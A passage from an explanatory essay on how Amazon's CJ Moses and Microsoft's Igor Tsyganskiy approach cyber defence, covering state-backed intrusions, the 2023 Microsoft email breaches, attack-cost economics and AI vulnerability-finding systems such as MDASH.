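One concerns Russian military intelligence, whose hackers targeted critical infrastructure in the West, especially energy companies, from 2021 to 2025. In the early years they exploited software flaws and also looked for network devices that customers had set up badly. By 2025 these devices had become their main way in and they were exploiting fewer flaws, according to AWS. This supports Moses's emphasis on fundamentals, because even a well-funded state will use an easy way in if there is one. But setting up the devices properly wouldn't necessarily keep these hackers out, since they could go back to exploiting flaws.

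Basic security measures were less effective against APT29, the group associated with Russia's foreign intelligence service. According to AWS, the group compromised websites and redirected some of their visitors to pages it controlled, where it tried to trick them into approving the attacker's device through Microsoft's genuine login process. Multi-factor login offers limited protection against this, because the victim completes the login for the attacker. In October 2024, the group had used web addresses that imitated Amazon's.

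Moses and his team linked North Korean hackers to tampering with several popular open-source libraries, the shared components that programmers build into their own software. Installing updates promptly is still good advice, but a company that does so may be among the first to receive malicious code if the source has been compromised.

Amazon has also reported on hackers who help aim physical weapons. In January 2024 an Iranian group called Imperial Kitten looked up a particular ship's location in tracking data. On 1 February Houthi forces, who are allied with Iran, fired a missile at that ship, SecurityWeek reported. The strike was ineffective. Amazon considers the connection unmistakable, though the timing alone can't prove that the hackers passed the location on. Moses told Lyons in June 2025, during Iran's conflict with Israel, that he was surprised by how little Iranian groups had taken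 up AI.

| Case | Attacker, according to Amazon | Main way in | Reported use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FortiGate | Russian-speaking, probably criminal | Weak passwords | Planning and programming |
| ARTEX | Criminals | Various | Agents ran much of the attack |
| Cairn | Linked to China, moderate confidence | Zero-day | Agents found and exploited the flaw |
| Energy companies | Russian military intelligence | Badly configured devices | None |
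| Compromised websites | APT29 | Tricking users into approving a login | None |
| Open-source libraries | North Korea-linked | Tampering with shared code | None in Amazon's summary |
| Ship tracking | Iran-linked | Access to location data | None |

Other companies have found clearer cases of states using AI. Microsoft said that Chinese state-backed hackers used ARTEX in an attack on ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. Wiz described similar attempts by a group aligned with the Chinese state. The lack of AI in Amazon's older state cases is therefore weak evidence of what governments were doing by late 2026.

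### Moving to post-quantum encryption

In December 2026, Moses called on companies to adopt post-quantum encryption to guard against a slower threat. A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that has long protected internet traffic. A spy agency can record encrypted messages now and keep them until such a computer can decrypt them, so data that must stay secret for decades is already at risk. Post-quantum encryption relies on mathematical problems that, as far as anyone knows, quantum computers can't solve quickly.

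A company might reasonably hesitate to spend years moving to a new encryption scheme if AI models are already finding weaknesses in it, such as the theoretical flaws Anthropic had reported days earlier. But waiting leaves its data under encryption that a quantum computer would certainly break, while a theoretical flaw may never lead to a practical attack.

Moses has the better case, mainly because companies can use an old encryption scheme and a new one together, so that an eavesdropper has to break both. The Anthropic result is a good reason to build systems in which engineers can replace a scheme quickly, in case an AI model finds a flaw that attackers can use.

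## Igor Tsyganskiy on raising the cost of an attack

Igor Tsyganskiy had to start with attacks on Microsoft itself, whereas CJ Moses mostly describes attacks on other organisations. When Tsyganskiy took over, Microsoft was still dealing with the Chinese theft of US government email and didn't yet know that Russian hackers were inside its corporate email.

The Chinese breach, in May and June 2023, depended on a stolen signing key. When someone logs in to an email service, the service issues a token, a digital pass that proves who they are. It signs the token with a secret key so that nobody else can forge one. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 obtained a key from 2016 and made its own tokens. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw made its tokens work on business and government accounts too. The group could open almost any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email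 service. It got into the mailboxes of over 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, investigated the breach. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) called the breach preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but put it off, and it lacked controls that other cloud companies had. It learned of the breach from the State Department, which had spotted it in a log available only with a premium service. Nine months later, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the key. It had also left an inaccurate explanation on its website for about four months after admitting the error to the board.

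The Russian breach was cruder. In late November 2023, the group that Amazon calls APT29 began trying common passwords across many accounts and got into an old test account, which it used to reach senior executives' email. In January, Microsoft (2024) said it had no evidence that the group had accessed source code or AI systems. In March, Microsoft (2024) said the group was using secrets from the stolen emails and had accessed some source code, but didn't mention AI systems.

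### What Microsoft says it has repaired

Microsoft had announced its Secure Future Initiative (SFI) in November 2023, two months before Tsyganskiy became CISO. The latest results are in Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), published that July:

- Multi-factor login of a kind that resists phishing covered 99.97% of pairs of users and devices.
- Microsoft had removed 1.4 million unused applications and ended public access to more than 732,000 resources.
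- "Cross-boundary credential isolation", which should stop a login stolen in one environment from working in another, had reached 98.7%.

Microsoft measured all of this itself and names no outside auditor in its summary. In *Accountability, oversight and AI*, Geller (2026) also attributes to company leaders the claim that the overhaul is working.

The clean-up is probably more important than the login figure. A percentage covers only the accounts a company knows about, and the Russians got in through an old account that few people were probably thinking about. An earlier update, reported by The Stack, put the number of unused applications removed at 730,000, and the total has since almost doubled. Multi-factor login wouldn't have stopped Storm-0558, which forged tokens instead of logging in. The July summary gives no figure for the protection of signing keys.

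### Making attacks more expensive

Tsyganskiy explained his thinking in February 2025 on Afternoon Cyber Tea's *The Power of Partnership in Cyber Defense*, a friendly interview with Ann Johnson, who worked for him. He said a company could make itself perfectly secure by switching everything off, but Microsoft has to keep running. He therefore wants to make attacking it more expensive, and sees a big difference between an attack that costs a dollar and one that costs a billion.

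If an attacker has a one in ten chance of stealing something worth $50 million, the attempt is worth $5 million on average, so a rational attacker won't spend more than that. A defender can deter the attacker by raising the cost above $5 million, cutting the chance of success, or reducing the value of the prize.

Tsyganskiy thinks companies can raise the cost of an attack further by defending themselves together. An attacker who spends $1 million on a new technique and uses it against 100 companies pays $10,000 per victim. If the first victim detects the technique and quickly warns the others, the attacker may have to spend another $1 million to reach the second.

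The 2023 breach shows how much this depends on openness. The State Department could warn Microsoft only because it had paid for the right log, and customers without that log were less likely to notice an intrusion. The review board recommended that cloud companies provide such logs at no extra charge. Tsyganskiy said that CISOs "only compete with threat actors", but their employers also compete for customers and may not want to disclose their failures.

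### Lists and graphs

Johnson recalled Tsyganskiy saying that attackers think in graphs while defenders think in lists, an idea that came from John Lambert, another Microsoft security expert. A graph here is a map of which accounts can control which applications, and which machines those applications can reach. Tsyganskiy compared it to a battle map.

In the Russian breach, for example, the hackers used a test account to reach an insecure application with elevated access to the corporate environment, then used the application to reach executives' email. A list of Microsoft's assets would have put the test account near the bottom, because it contained little of value, but a graph would have shown the whole route.

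Such a graph is hard to keep up to date. A company with 1,000 accounts and machines could have up to 999,000 one-way connections between them, and the actual connections change whenever somebody installs a program or joins a team. Microsoft has noted that most defenders still keep their data in tables. Tsyganskiy said that combining graphs with AI "gives me hope".

Some evidence now supports his view. Microsoft has built a system of AI agents that examines a cloud service's code, permissions, network and running state together, looking for weaknesses that are dangerous only in combination. Microsoft says its engineers confirmed more than 90% of the findings. This suggests few false alarms, but it doesn't show how many dangerous combinations the agents missed.

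Attackers can also use AI to map a network, as the FortiGate attacker did, but AI mapping probably helps defenders more, provided they do it before anyone breaks in. A company can read its own records, while an intruder has to discover the connections from inside and risks setting off an alarm.

### Old equipment and new attack tools

Tsyganskiy also looks for what he calls a "depreciation mismatch", where attackers replace their tools faster than defenders replace what they are protecting. A well-run company might replace its hardware every three to four years, while attackers change their software every month to six weeks. Attack tools therefore go through 24 to 48 generations before the company replaces a machine. If it replaces machines at a steady rate, the average one is halfway through its life and 12 to 24 generations behind. Some refinery equipment lasts 50 years, which is 600 generations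 at one a month.

These numbers exaggerate the problem for maintained software. Microsoft releases security updates every month, so a computer bought three years ago may be running code released last week. Counting generations also assumes that newer tools are better, yet the Russian hackers got into Microsoft by guessing passwords, one of the oldest methods.

The idea works better for things that updates don't replace, such as old accounts, permissions and keys. Tsyganskiy told Johnson that "Microsoft has no legacy", then said its legacy systems were about seven to ten years old. The stolen signing key was seven years old when Storm-0558 used it. Both breaches support his concern about age more than his confidence in Microsoft.

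AI could shorten both cycles. Tsyganskiy expected it to make attackers change tools even faster, but it can also help defenders find and repair flaws between hardware purchases. The gap will grow only if attackers speed up more than defenders do.

### Attackers with government budgets

Making attacks harder deters some criminals, such as the FortiGate attacker, who moved on when a target was well defended. Government-backed groups are harder to deter. Researchers have tracked Storm-0558 for more than 20 years and linked it to the theft of secret login data from the security company RSA in 2011. The month after Microsoft discovered APT29's attack, the group increased some parts of it, including password guessing, as much as tenfold. Microsoft described a "sustained, significant commitment" of resources.

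But even a rich government has a limited number of good hackers, and those attacking Microsoft can't work on something else. Guessing the password to a test account also takes very little effort. Attacking Microsoft took far less effort than might make a spy agency hesitate, so the company could still make it much harder.

Against a determined state, limiting what an attacker can gain may work better than making the attack more expensive. A spy agency would value a key that opens almost every mailbox far more than one that opens a single customer's mailboxes. Separating systems so that each key opens less is part of Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative (SFI). This is harder with model weights, because a thief who gets the whole file gets the whole model.

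### AI and the price of finding a flaw

The most serious problem for Tsyganskiy's argument is that AI can make attacks cheaper even if a company's defences stay the same. An attack costs less if an AI model can find in a day a flaw that would take an expert six weeks. Anthropic said in April 2026 that the cost, effort and expertise needed to find and exploit flaws had all "dropped dramatically".

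Defenders can respond by using the same AI to find flaws first. If they fix the easy ones, the rest should take attackers more effort to find. This was the idea behind Project Glasswing, which gave Microsoft, Amazon, Google and other organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws. One had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, and automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting it.

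Old flaws like this are encouraging for defenders, because they only have to fix each one once. But new code brings new flaws, so defenders have to keep searching, preferably before releasing the code. Microsoft planned to use models such as Mythos Preview while developing its own software and to scan selected open-source programs, according to its *AI-powered defense for an AI-accelerated threat landscape*.

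In a brief public statement on Glasswing, Tsyganskiy praised the model's result on Microsoft's CTI-REALM benchmark and said he looked forward to working with Anthropic and the industry "to improve security outcomes for all", SecurityBrief US reported. This fits his belief in joint defence. CTI-REALM tests how well a model can build ways to detect attacks, so the result is only indirect evidence of how well the model finds flaws.

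### Microsoft's flaw-finding system

Better evidence comes from MDASH, a Microsoft system that uses more than 100 specialised AI agents to search code for flaws. It first maps the code and the places where outside data enters. Most of the agents then look for a particular kind of flaw, and others debate whether each finding is real. Taesoo Kim, who leads the research, explained in Microsoft's *From research to reality* that one agent argues as a defensive software developer and another as someone writing an exploit. Finally, MDASH tries to prove that the flaw exists, for example by making a PDF that crashes a PDF viewer.

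In May 2026 Microsoft announced that MDASH had helped its researchers find 16 flaws in Windows, four of them critical. One was in the service that sets up encrypted connections, including those to some company VPNs. Two parts of the program kept track of the same piece of memory, and each released it when finished. An attacker could trigger this mistake by sending two specially made packets to a machine that accepted such connections, and could potentially take control of it without a password. The error spanned six files, so a model that looked at one file at a time would have missed it.

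Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* reported that MDASH also scored 88.45% on CyberGym, a public benchmark of 1,507 tasks based on real flaws. CyberGym gives a system the faulty code and a short description of the flaw, then asks for an input that triggers it. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, so the Windows discoveries are more impressive than the score. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* reported ten more Windows flaws in June, two of them rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

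The latest score depends on what counts as success. Suleyman and Gallot (2026), in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*, advertised 96% for a version in which a cheaper Microsoft model does most of the work. CircleID noted at the time that this result wasn't on CyberGym's public leaderboard. Microsoft's clarification of 13 August gave three figures.

| Measure | What MDASH had to do | Score |
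|---|---|---|
| Any crash | Crash the program through any flaw | 96% |
| Target | Trigger a known flaw with at least one of its attempts | 90.4% |
| Final submission | Choose one attempt, which had to trigger a known flaw | 86.3% |

The leaderboard uses the last figure. It is lower than May's 88.45%, but CyberGym introduced this stricter measure in July, so the difference doesn't mean MDASH got worse.

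Microsoft's Autonomous Code Security team built MDASH. Several members, including Kim, came from Team Atlanta, which had won a US government competition for AI systems that find and repair flaws. The May announcement doesn't mention Tsyganskiy. He oversees the teams that write software for Microsoft's own defence, and has written of a "rapid shift towards AI based cyber defense", SecurityWeek reported. It is unclear whether he had any part in MDASH, so its results are evidence about his argument but shouldn't be credited to him.

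Those results support the claim that defenders can get ahead, at least when they own the code. Microsoft can search its private source code before releasing Windows, and attackers usually can't. With open-source software, both sides can read the same code. Microsoft achieved its May score with generally available models, so a capable attacker could build something similar. Kim's team wants MDASH to work on programs without source code, and if that becomes easy, Microsoft will lose some of its advantage.

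### Why fixes have to arrive in time

Finding a flaw before attackers do protects people only once the fix is installed. Microsoft can install fixes itself on its cloud services, but customers who run its software on their own machines have to install the updates, and some take weeks.

Releasing a fix can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what was wrong. Suppose a hospital installs updates after 21 days. If attackers need 14 days to turn a fix into a working attack, the hospital is exposed for seven days. If AI cuts those 14 days to one, the hospital is exposed for 20 days, even though Microsoft found the flaw first.

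When Microsoft releases a fix, it tries to cover this gap by also updating its Defender security product to recognise attacks on the flaw. That may protect Defender customers, but it won't necessarily catch every version of an attack. Finding flaws faster also means more updates for the hospital's staff to test and install. Unless they can speed up too, AI could make Microsoft's cloud safer while leaving the hospital's own servers easier to attack.
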